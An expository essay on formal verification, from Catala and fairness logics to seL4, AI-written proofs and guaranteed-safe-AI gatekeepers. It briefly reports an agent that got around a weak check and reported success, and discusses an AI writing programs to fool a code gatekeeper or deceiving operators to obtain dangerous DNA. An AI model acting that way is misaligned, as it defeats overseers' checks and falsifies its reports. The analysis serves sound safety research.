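*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for *computational law*, such as taxes, pensions and family benefits. This choice avoids most open texture, because the text of these statutes describes a calculation and officials are not normally expected to use judgement. Mistakes in software that applies this kind of law can still ruin people. France's military payroll, for example, involves 174 bonuses and supplements. Three successive attempts to modernise its software failed, and some military spouses received a paycheck of three cents.

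Their running example is section 121 of the US tax code, on people who sell their home at a profit. The profit is tax-free if the seller owned the home, and used it as a principal residence, for at least two of the previous five years. A later paragraph caps the tax-free amount at $250,000, and another replaces this with $500,000 for some married couples. Programmers usually list special cases first, but statutes put the general rule first and then modify it, sometimes pages later. Catala keeps the order of the statute. The encoder defines the cap as $250,000 and then adds a definition marked "exception", with its own condition. To find the cap for a particular taxpayer, the program checks the exceptions:

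- If exactly one applies, it gives the result.
- If none applies, the general rule does.
- If two or more apply and neither is an exception to the other, the program stops with an error.

Suppose a couple sell their home at a $400,000 profit and file jointly. Both lived there long enough, one of them owned it long enough, and neither has used the exemption in the past two years. The exception applies, so they pay no tax on the profit. If one spouse had lived elsewhere, the exception would not apply. Their cap would then be the sum of the caps each would have had if unmarried, $250,000 plus $0, and the remaining $150,000 would be taxable.

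If the encoder forgot to mark the second cap as an exception, both caps would apply to the first couple and the program would stop. Merigoux and colleagues treat such a conflict as a sign of a programming error or a fatal flaw in the law. Stopping is the right response in a tax office, where the couple can wait for a lawyer to review the problem, but an aircraft short of fuel cannot wait, so it needs a ranking that always produces an answer.

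Writing the program revealed several hidden choices. Catala has no built-in unit for a year, so the encoder has to write "two years" as a number of days. A tax regulation fixes the year at 365 days for this section, which makes two years 730 days. Someone who owned a house from 1 March 2023 to 28 February 2025 therefore qualifies, although two calendar years would have been one day longer because 2024 was a leap year. The encoding also shows that the periods of ownership and residence need not overlap, so a tenant who lives in a house for two years, buys it, moves out and sells it two years later can qualify. When the team encoded French family benefits, they found a bug in the government's official implementation.

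Merigoux and colleagues used the proof assistant F* to prove the correctness of the core steps of Catala's compiler, which translates Catala code into an executable program. No proof covers the translation from the statute into Catala. For that translation, they rely on a lawyer and a programmer working side by side, with each paragraph of the law printed directly above its code so that both can compare them.

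Some open texture also remains in the inputs. The program receives a list of the periods when the taxpayer used the house as a "principal residence". Someone who divides the year between a city flat and a seaside house has to decide which is the principal residence before the calculation starts, and a tax inspector may disagree.

### Two exact definitions of a fair score

Researchers have given fairness many exact definitions, which seem to avoid such vagueness but can be incompatible with one another.

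COMPAS is a program used in American criminal justice to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica journalists reported in *Machine Bias* that it was biased against black defendants, because among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, since similar shares of the black and white defendants rated high-risk did reoffend. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness, both reasonable.

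An invented example shows why a score can rarely satisfy both. Groups A and B have 100 people each, and 50 people in A and 20 in B will reoffend. In each group, the score flags 80% of the reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged (80%) | 40 | 16 |
| Everyone flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged wrongly | 10 | 4 |
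| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False-positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a person in group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get one. Better programming can't remove the difference as long as the score makes mistakes. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, t the share of reoffenders whom the score flags, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend. Out of the whole group, the score correctly flags pt and flags pt/v in total, so it wrongly flags pt(1 − v)/v. Dividing by the 1 − p who don't reoffend gives

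false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × t × (1 − v)/v

If t and v are the same for both groups but p differs, the false-positive rates must also differ, unless the score flags no reoffenders (t = 0) or flags only reoffenders (v = 1). Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in a 2017 study of tools like COMPAS.

A court could equalise the rates by flagging 12 more people in group B who won't reoffend. Both false-positive rates would then be 20%, but only half of the flagged people in group B would reoffend, compared with 80% in group A. Judges would detain people in group B on weaker evidence, and nobody in group A would be better off.

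If a designer writes both definitions into a specification, along with the two groups' different rates of reoffending, no imperfect score can satisfy it. A prover can detect this conflict but can't determine which definition to drop. *Declarative Ethics for AI Systems* (Hooker, 2024) proposes treating group fairness as an optimisation problem instead, and training the system to maximise an explicit social welfare function. Some score will always rank best under such a function, but someone has to write it. For a risk score, that means deciding how many people it is acceptable to detain wrongly to prevent one crime.

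### A deontic logic tested on COMPAS and loans

Priya T.V. and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, choose a third definition, under which a system is fair if it does not consider sensitive attributes such as race or gender. The score in the example could meet this definition, since it might produce those numbers without any information about group membership.

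Their logic adds temporal operators to standard deontic logic. Its axioms include that an ethical system is always fair, that an unfair system is biased, and that a biased system is not ethical. They prove from the last two that a system that ever loses fairness eventually violates ethics. The proof is valid, but it only joins two axioms. They also prove that a system with biased training will eventually lose its bias in use if it keeps learning. This follows from an axiom that systems which keep learning eventually lose their bias, which has to be tested by experiment.

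One axiom counts any system as ethical if an external algorithm explains its decisions. Since every ethical system also counts as fair, a bank could prove that a discriminatory lending program is fair by attaching an explanation tool to it, which surely wasn't the intent.

Priya T.V. and Rao then used Z3, an automated solver, to check five properties of COMPAS and five of a loan-approval system against datasets of recorded decisions. Each system satisfied some properties and failed others, and they conclude that neither is ethical. To run the check, they had to replace each phrase in a property with something in the data. For COMPAS, "the system considers sensitive attributes of this person" became "this person is African-American", and "the system assesses this person" became "the records show that this person reoffended". Putting the replacements back into the formulas changes their meaning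 a great deal:

| Property as described | What the formula requires of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The lender must decide every application | The lender ought to approve or not approve each application | Satisfied |
| The lender must not base decisions on gender | Every applicant ought to be a woman whom the lender turns down | Not satisfied |
| Rejected applicants may appeal | Rejected applicants may at some time be people without an approval | Satisfied |
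| COMPAS must assess people without using sensitive attributes | Everyone who is not African-American ought to be a recorded reoffender | Not satisfied |

The first formula is a logical truth, so every lender satisfies it, even one that never answers its letters. The second goes wrong because it forbids the statement "if the applicant is a woman, the lender approves", which in classical logic is false only when the applicant is a woman and the lender rejects her. Chisholm's puzzle exposed the same kind of problem with "if". None of the four results is evidence about whether either system discriminates.

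Another loan property requires the same decision for any two applicants with similar incomes and credit scores, and the recorded decisions broke it. Priya T.V. and Rao report a disparity between men and women in that dataset, which is a good reason to investigate. But a lender can break this property without any prejudice. Suppose that scores within 10 points of each other count as similar, and that another property requires the lender to approve anyone with a score of at least 650. An applicant with 640 and the same income is similar to one with 650, so the lender has to approve both. The same then applies to 630, 620, and so on. If there are applicants at every step, the two properties together require the lender to approve everyone, so giving "similar" an exact definition did not remove the word's vagueness. Philosophers call this the *sorites paradox*, after the puzzle of how many grains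 of sand one can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap.

Priya T.V. and Rao say that they check recorded decisions, not the inside of a model, and that their findings are not claims about the deployed systems. They also say that they capture only some of the competing ideas of fairness. With better formulas, their method could still be useful because it would identify a specific pair of applicants whom a lender treated differently, and a regulator could ask the lender why.

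### Whether a visible rule is better than a hidden one

The usual reply is that somebody's values will govern the decision anyway, and that a precise rule people can dispute is better than one hidden in a neural network or an official's habits. Drechsler and Plump accept that formalisation can't settle a disagreement about values, but they argue that it exposes the disagreement, and they want specifications to have version numbers so that people can see what changed. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) goes further towards accountability by letting critics trace where its norms came from. For a study of mental health through financial data, the researchers took norms from their own ethics review, a data-protection impact assessment and the EU AI Act, then wrote them in deontic temporal logic.

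The loan properties support the reply because anyone who reads the published formulas can find the mistakes in them, while the same mistakes inside a trained model might go unnoticed for years. The people who encoded the law in Catala found the benefits bug in a similar way.

But this only works if people read the formulas, and most will only see the word "verified" or "satisfied". A rejected applicant who is told that her right to appeal is "proven" is unlikely to notice that "appeal" in the formula refers only to a column recording her rejection. Formulas can also fix a definition too early. Legislators who would never agree on a definition of good character can agree to leave it to the courts, which then develop it case by case. If the person encoding the law replaces the phrase with "no convictions in the past ten years", that process ends without the legislators voting on it.

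Language models reduce the work of drafting formulas but not the work of reading them. Drechsler and Plump propose that formal tools check a model's draft properties for consistency and redundancy before experts approve them. Such tools should flag the lender's duty to approve or not approve as redundant, because it is a logical truth. They would not flag "this person is African-American" as a translation of "the system considers race", because it contradicts nothing. Experts would have to catch the mistranslation themselves, and they might approve formulas less carefully when a model can produce hundreds in an afternoon.

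The reply is therefore strongest when the encoding keeps the contested words visible to people. The nationality program returned the result that Peter is a citizen *if* he is of good character, so an official still had to consider his character. But a robot's gatekeeper must either allow an action or block it, so unless a person can judge the condition in time, the designer has to decide in advance what the vague word means.

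## Verified software and the theorems on what cannot be verified

Requirements are easier to state exactly when they concern only the inside of a computer. Unlike "good character", the rule "program A must not write to program B's memory" has an exact meaning, because engineers designed both the programs and the memory. Verified software therefore shows what proof can achieve when the specification is not in dispute.

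### The seL4 microkernel

A *kernel* is the part of an operating system that manages the hardware and controls what each program may use, so an error in it can defeat every other protection. A *microkernel* is kept as small as possible and leaves jobs such as running the file system to ordinary programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, published a proof for a microkernel called seL4. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, whereas Linux has millions.

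The team wrote a specification of what each call to the kernel does, and proved that the C code never does anything the specification rules out. The proof shows that if the code and the specification start in matching states and a call takes the code to a new state, the specification allows a step to a state that matches it. By induction, the two still match after any number of calls, so the kernel never overruns a buffer and always finishes a call. Later proofs showed that a program can change only the memory for which it holds a *capability*, an unforgeable token of access.

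Writing the kernel took about two person-years and proving it correct took about 20, although nine of those went into tools that other projects could reuse. The proof uncovered 144 bugs in the C code, where testing had found 16.

The 2009 theorem assumed that the compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. A later proof covered the compiled program on one type of processor, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. The theorems also don't describe how long anything takes. In 2018 researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which extract secrets by measuring how long a processor takes to fetch data. These attacks don't contradict the seL4 proofs, because they use a feature of the hardware that the model leaves out.

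### Attackers on board a helicopter

DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested this kind of software against professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. The attackers could take over an ordinary quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt its software with verified components and with programming languages that prevent common memory errors. The attackers had six weeks and the full source code but did not find a way to break into the rebuilt version.

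The programme then moved to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Its mission computer ran seL4, with an unverified copy of Linux in a separate compartment to operate the camera. DARPA gave the attackers full control of that compartment, and they could crash the compartment but couldn't get out of it or disturb the rest of the aircraft.

This is strong evidence for the approach, because the verified kernel confined code that nobody had verified. The trial also tested the proof's assumption that the real hardware behaves like the model. But it didn't test whether the helicopter flies sensibly. Compromised camera software could still send false pictures to any program allowed to receive them, and the kernel would deliver them correctly.

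### Proofs written by AI agents

At seL4's rate of 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years to verify. AI has reduced this cost. In November 2026 Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced that Google DeepMind's agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of Signal, the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. The work took four weeks. As Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes, the team checked the compiled program instead of its source code. The main stages were:

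1. Agents wrote Lean definitions of the machine, including its instructions, memory and system calls.
2. People and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one.
3. Agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol.
4. They wrote another 5.3 million lines to prove that the program's instructions do what the specifications require.
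5. Agents audited the result and flagged about 1% of it for people to examine.

The announcement's summary gives a lower count, of over three million lines. The theorems cover, among other things, *forward secrecy*, which means that stealing today's keys doesn't expose old messages, and *post-compromise security*, which means that a conversation becomes private again after a temporary break-in. The team also put two long-fixed bugs back into test copies. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the system produced a machine-checked proof that each faulty version was insecure. The specifications were therefore strict enough to exclude at least two real mistakes.

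EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the agents verified a small command-line program linked with Signal's library, and only for conversations between two people. The proofs exclude key generation and rest on assumptions about the basic cryptographic operations. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could read every message and the theorems would still be true. Readers also have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine definitions, which would take 260 hours to check at 100 lines an hour.

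DeepMind had a head start from earlier verification work at Signal, and Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* notes that DeepMind has not disclosed the cost. According to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*, Chaudhuri told Wired that there is "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all the world's software.

Other projects report similar savings. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that agents moved CompCert, a verified C compiler, from one proof language to another in six weeks. The original proof took six years, but a port is easier because it starts from a finished proof. Slides from Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describe a proof about a component of the programming language Move that took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. *Verifying Rust cryptography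 in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how Microsoft is verifying new code in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library used in Windows and Azure. Governments also fund such tools, for instance through the British Safeguarded AI programme.

Making proofs easier to produce does not close the old gaps in what they cover. Bowne and Spindler (2026), in *Formally Verified Code*, discuss lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had verified. A tester ran it 105 million times on generated inputs and found two bugs, both in code outside the proof. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports 22 completed proofs for the library behind the xz compression tools, and a previously unnoticed misuse of null pointers. An attacker had smuggled a backdoor into this library, but as the paper points out, he used the release process and not a memory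 error, so proofs of memory safety would not have stopped him.

Some defects are in the verified code itself. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that agents wrote and proved. One key-derivation step had its parts in the wrong order but passed every check. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

### Saying what the program should do

The DeepMind team wrote that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and that most of its effort went into specifications. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the company's staff, when verifying a cryptographic protocol, also spent most of their time on statements and definitions, which they reviewed over dozens of rounds.

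Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that the main obstacle to reliable software is now turning a user's informal request into a precise specification. His example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears more than once, giving 1, 3, 4. A language model will usually pick the first reading without asking the user which one they meant. A proof that the code meets the first reading doesn't help a user who meant the second.

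Even experts can miss errors in short specifications. In another of Lahiri's examples, a program should return the elements that two lists have in common. A language model specified that everything in the result must appear in both lists and that the result must contain no repeats. Expert reviewers rated this specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The first condition should have said that an element is in the result *if and only if* it appears in both lists.

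Lahiri and his colleagues detect such errors with tests. A specification is *sound* for a test if it allows the correct output. Its *completeness* is the share of deliberately wrong outputs that it rules out. Suppose the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, so the correct result is 2, 3:

| Wrong output | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Empty list | Allowed | Ruled out |
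| 2, 3, 4 | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| 2, 2, 3 | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Completeness | 50% | 100% |

Lahiri accepts that only the user can say whether a specification is right, so he proposes asking the user short questions about concrete cases. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds an input on which they disagree, and asks the user which output they want. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it.

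This works well when the user can recognise the right answer at a glance, as with a list of numbers. A hospital's overseers can't do the same for a treatment plan whose effects appear months later, and their answers about ten cases may not determine the right answer for an eleventh. Chaudhuri, quoted in Xataka, worries that AI systems might end up writing both the goals and the proofs that those goals are met. As agents write more of the specifications, people will face more pressure to approve them unread.

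### Rice's theorem

Even if the specification is exactly right, mathematics limits what a verifier can do. In 1953 Henry Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

The reason is that such an algorithm could solve a problem already known to be unsolvable. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever open a certain safe. For any program M, we could write a new program that simulates M and opens the safe only when M finishes. We could then use the checker on the new program to find out whether M ever finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every M, because one could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite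 of what the algorithm predicts.

The theorem doesn't imply that any particular program is unverifiable. It also allows a checker that is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer, which is how a strict gatekeeper works.

### No finite rulebook

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks how much such a gatekeeper must miss. It reads a program that an AI assistant has written and decides whether to let it run. It has two rulebooks, one for what is allowed and one for what is forbidden. The main assumptions are:

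- The assistant can write any program, with no limit on its running time or memory.
- Whether a program is permitted depends only on what an observer can see it do.
- Each verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. A proof is one example.

He considers three rules separately and asks whether certificates can identify every violation, or every compliant program, without mistakes:

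| Rule | Every violation? | Every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |

A violation of the first rule is easy to certify, because the gatekeeper can run the program until it opens the safe. Compliance is harder to certify. Suppose a rulebook had certificates for all the safe programs and no others. Then the program "simulate M, then open the safe" would have a certificate whenever M runs forever. We could always find out whether M finishes by running it while searching for a certificate, but Turing proved that no method can do this for every program.

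For the third rule, neither compliance nor violation can always be certified. Suppose a program responds to request number n by simulating M for n steps, then answers if M is still running and hangs otherwise. This program answers every request exactly when M never finishes. A second program simulates M first and answers requests only once M has finished, so it violates the rule exactly when M never finishes. Certificates for all compliant programs, or for all violations, would therefore again reveal which programs run forever.

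For any sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that the rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, it would have certified a program that opens the safe, which is a violation. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies it, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checker.

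That argument is itself a proof that the program is safe, as long as the rulebook is sound. A second rulebook could include the first one's soundness as a premise and certify the program, but it would fail to certify another safe program built to search the second rulebook. The theorem therefore shows that each fixed set of rules fails to certify some safe programs, but it doesn't identify a safe program that nobody can ever certify.

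A time limit makes every question answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for the full time. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than that in the worst case. A program can run the checker on its own code and do the opposite of what the checker predicts, which makes any early verdict wrong.

To measure how often this obstruction matters, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A test of eight steps missed 30.2% of the longest unsafe programs, while tests of 128 steps or more missed none of any length. He concludes that the obstruction comes from programs written to exploit it. This is reassuring for ordinary software but less so for a gatekeeper checking a capable AI's code, because the AI might write such programs to get its code approved.

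### An argument from complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) reaches a similar-sounding conclusion from a different starting point. Hasan encodes one decision of an AI system as a string x, which contains the input, the output and the policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity.

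Hasan assumes that the verifier is a sound formal theory that can express statements about P and K, and that a program can list its proofs. He also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed fraction of the strings of that length are compliant. A counting argument then shows that some compliant strings are highly complex, because there are too few short programs to print them all.

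His theorem is that for every large enough n, the theory cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) ∧ K(x) > n

Suppose a formal theory could prove, for some large n, that a particular string x has no description shorter than n bits. Then a short program could go through all the theory's proofs, stop at the first proof of such a statement, and print its x. This program needs only a fixed amount of text plus the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down. For large n that is far less than n, so x would have a description shorter than n bits, although the theory has proved that it has none. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin used this argument in the 1970s to show that a formal theory can prove high complexity only up to some limit.

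Hasan's theorem doesn't support the conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity. It rules out proving that a decision is both compliant and complex, but not proving compliance alone. For example, if the policy is that a car's speed command must not exceed 50 km/h, a checker only has to compare one number with 50, however complex the camera image in the input is. This checker certifies every compliant decision, and there are enough of them to meet Hasan's assumption.

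He recommends that systems attach a proof to each decision. This is sensible, but his result gives no special reason for it. If compliant decisions had no proofs in the verifier's theory, a system could not attach one that the verifier would accept.

### Software built to be verified

The usual reply to these theorems is that developers don't need to verify arbitrary programs, only the ones they build for the purpose. seL4 supports this reply. Its proofs establish that certain things never happen in a program meant to run indefinitely, a kind of claim that no set of rules can certify for every program. Klein's team designed the kernel to make these proofs possible. They first wrote a prototype in Haskell, which is easier to reason about, and avoided features of C that make proofs hard, such as function pointers. They also moved decisions about memory allocation out of the kernel.

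Pérez-Acle states the reply precisely. Let P be the set of all permitted programs and O the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. It then needs a checkable set A with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

which contains everything in O and nothing forbidden. Linux already uses such a set. It lets users add small programs to the kernel, but only if a built-in verifier can prove them safe, and it refuses some safe ones. An AI that writes a program to defeat this kind of gatekeeper achieves only a refusal. The theorems therefore limit how useful a sound gatekeeper can be, but they don't make it unsafe.

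The loss of usefulness can be large. In tests on very small models, Pérez-Acle found that a crude list, which admits only models without the forbidden operation, accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. A better verifier would accept more, and an AI that must supply a proof with its code can learn to write code that is easy to verify.

The reply is much weaker for systems that learn, though not because of Rice's theorem. A neural network with fixed weights takes a fixed number of steps on each input, so questions about its output can in principle be answered. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took inputs such as distance and speed, so the researchers could state exactly what the advice should be. A modern language model is many millions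 of times larger. More importantly, nobody can write down what its output should be for each input. The same is true of a network that detects pedestrians, because no formula over pixels defines "a person is ahead". Developers train a network because they can't write this specification, so they can't build the network to meet it.

If a system keeps learning, a proof about its weights stops applying once those weights change. Designers can avoid this problem by verifying a fixed layer around the learned part. For example, one proof about the safe following distance covers every controller that stays within the limits. The seL4 kernel could be such a layer for an AI agent, confining it to certain files and connections whatever its weights. But if the agent is allowed to send email, the kernel won't stop it from sending a fraudulent one. To prevent that, developers would also need rules about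 what the agent's individual actions do outside the computer.

Such rules have to describe the world in which the agent acts. seL4's proofs cover every program that might run on the kernel, including hostile ones, because programs can affect the kernel only through the processor's instructions, which the manufacturer lists in a published manual. Even that manual omitted the timing effects behind Spectre. A proof that a robot harms nobody in a hospital ward depends on what patients and visitors might do, and no manual lists that. Engineers can design the robot and its software for verification, but they can't redesign the people around it.

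## Guaranteed Safe AI and the British Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that nobody can write an exact model of something like a hospital ward. In their approach, which they call *guaranteed safe AI*, the guarantee can be a proof that a system never breaks its specification, or just an upper limit on the probability that it does. They want AI developers to make the kind of progress that bridge engineers made. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

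Dalrymple and colleagues require the specification to express how much risk society accepts, and the verifier to supply a proof or a numerical guarantee that the AI meets it. The world model must cover every future effect of the AI that is relevant to the specification. Taken literally, this is as demanding as the complete list of causes that a successor-state axiom needs. They relax the requirement by letting the model be vague, as long as it errs on the side of caution.

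### From a proof to a bound

A *policy*, π, is the rule by which the AI chooses actions from what it has observed. For each state of the world and each action, the world model m gives a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each policy and model, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). In a simple case, where δ is the highest acceptable probability of harm, the verifier has to show that

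P(harm) ≤ δ under every distribution that m allows

The set represents ignorance that a single probability would hide. An engineer can measure how often a sensor fails, but nobody knows the probability that a visitor will lean on a particular bed rail. Economists call this *Knightian* uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people by listing a range of possible behaviours and having the verifier check each of them, so the model doesn't have to predict what anyone will do.

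They also grade the options for each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited; 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | 5: none, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |
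| Specification | 0: none | 2: natural language that a black-box AI interprets; 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic with neural networks supplying the meaning of some concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 2: standard tests; 4: automated attacks on the system; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

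They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But a high level on one scale doesn't make up for a weakness on another. The parcel robot's proof was short enough to read, which puts it at the top of the verifier scale, yet the robot would still have driven in on an unregistered visitor.

### How a vague model can support a proof

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, explains the cautious kind of vagueness with a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees. The model can be accurate without giving the exact temperature. It is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows every behaviour the real system can show, and perhaps more.

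Let R be the set of things the real system can do, M the set of things the model allows, and S the set of things the specification allows. If the model is sound, R ⊆ M. The verifier proves that M ⊆ S. Together these give

R ⊆ M ⊆ S

so the real system meets the specification. Suppose the temperature is that of a room full of batteries, and the specification sets a limit it must not exceed:

| Model's claim | Hottest the room really gets | Limit | Can the verifier prove safety? | Is the room safe? |
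|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50° | 42° | 60° | Yes | Yes |
| Below 50° | 42° | 45° | No | Yes |
| Below 50° | 63° | 60° | Yes | No |

This is a good answer to the objection that no model matches reality exactly. The model can leave out air currents and the state of each battery, and it doesn't require complete data about the starting conditions. If the limit is 60°, a bound of "below 50°" is enough for the verifier.

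With a limit of 45°, the same claim is too loose to permit anything, even though the room never gets hotter than 42°. If the room can reach 63°, the model is not an overapproximation, and the proof doesn't show that the room is safe. The logic can't distinguish this case from the safe one, so someone has to establish that R ⊆ M by studying the room.

Bounds also tend to get looser over time. Suppose the room starts at 20° and, under the model, can warm by up to 2° a minute. After 20 minutes the upper bound is 60°, so the verifier can't approve a longer run, even if the real temperature has barely changed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving the AI for a limited period and then checking again. Ammann describes a related design with a simple backup controller, where the verifier only has to prove that the backup can still bring the system to safety, not that the AI's plan is safe for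 ever.

For the batteries, suppose the backup cooling takes five minutes to work and the system checks the temperature every minute. After a reading of T, the room can warm by 2° before the next check and by another 10° while the cooling starts. The AI may therefore stay in control as long as T + 12 ≤ 60, which means T ≤ 48. This keeps the approximation useful for hours or years, because each new reading replaces an old bound. But it depends on having a state the system can safely retreat to, which a surgical robot halfway through an operation may not have.

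A model can also include a margin for its own errors. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a policy that meets the specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37%. Raising it to 99% would require an ε of about one in 100,000. An engineer can estimate ε for a thermometer from its past errors, but has no such data for a cause that nobody has thought of. In an open world, ε is therefore partly a guess, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that guess is.

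### A gatekeeper for DNA synthesis

The best-known example in this debate is a machine that makes DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro consider terrorists who use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it, and spread it with drones. To prevent this, they propose that the design software, the computer chips, the synthesis machine and the drones should all work only with a proof of safety. Programs would be *proof-carrying code*, which comes with a checkable proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware would enforce what they call *provable contracts* by checking each action against formal rules before the device carries it out, and would erase its cryptographic keys if it detected tampering.

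They consider this the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at human level or above. Part of their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation that fits them. They conclude that if no proof exists that a system is safe, there must be a way to violate its safety, and a hostile AI may find it. But the theorem shows only that some situation fitting the axioms violates safety. That situation may be impossible in reality, like the one in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. The argument works for a finite computer with a complete description, but a safety proof for a machine in a laboratory may be missing only because the axioms leave out a premise it needs.

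The subject of the proof also matters. Andrew Dickson, who wrote a detailed critique of both proposals, interpreted the aim as proving that a DNA sequence is harmless. He argued that this would require simulating a virus and an entire human body, possibly over years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

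Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never meant an automatic system to judge which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, L, and the machine would only have to satisfy

∀s (Synthesise(s) → s ∈ L)

This formula contains no biology, and a small program can check it. It also uses the closed-world assumption cautiously, as the softbot did when its database listed the backed-up files. The machine rejects anything not on the list, including pathogens nobody has imagined.

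The list also excludes every harmless sequence the board hasn't considered. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of just 100 bases, and research laboratories often want new ones. The board also has to be right about each entry, and about what a customer could make by joining permitted pieces together. The proof is easy because biologists make the difficult judgements. The list is still worth having, because an AI could no longer get a dangerous sequence by persuading or deceiving a machine's operator, though it might try the same on the board.

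Ammann suggested a more ambitious way to show that a virus can't infect people. A model could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair would let the virus in. This requires modelling only a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a body. It is an overapproximation because it would also block some useful gene therapies, which need to enter cells. But it is sound only for that one route to harm. It doesn't cover someone inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with gene-editing tools, a risk Dickson had already pointed out. It also doesn't cover sequences for making toxic chemicals, which Dalrymple and colleagues want their gatekeeper to reject too.

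Dickson also asked how a buyer would know that a machine is the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes to its circuits. Checking the proof can't establish this, so someone also has to inspect the machine. Ammann proposes tying the proof to the machine cryptographically and using hardware that shows if it has been tampered with. She accepts that the buyer then has to trust the hardware.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

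Dickson's general objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. He cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that certain bugs would not make its landing software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only around a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of it.

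Omohundro replied that engineers in every field handle a complicated world with simplified models and design rules. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that give strong assurance that a chip will behave as intended. He added that physicists have a complete formal account of the fundamental laws behind everyday events. Other participants in the discussion doubted that this helps much, because engineers mostly choose their simplifications case by case and test them by experiment. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even with perfect physics, one would need facts about human cells to tell whether a molecule is toxic.

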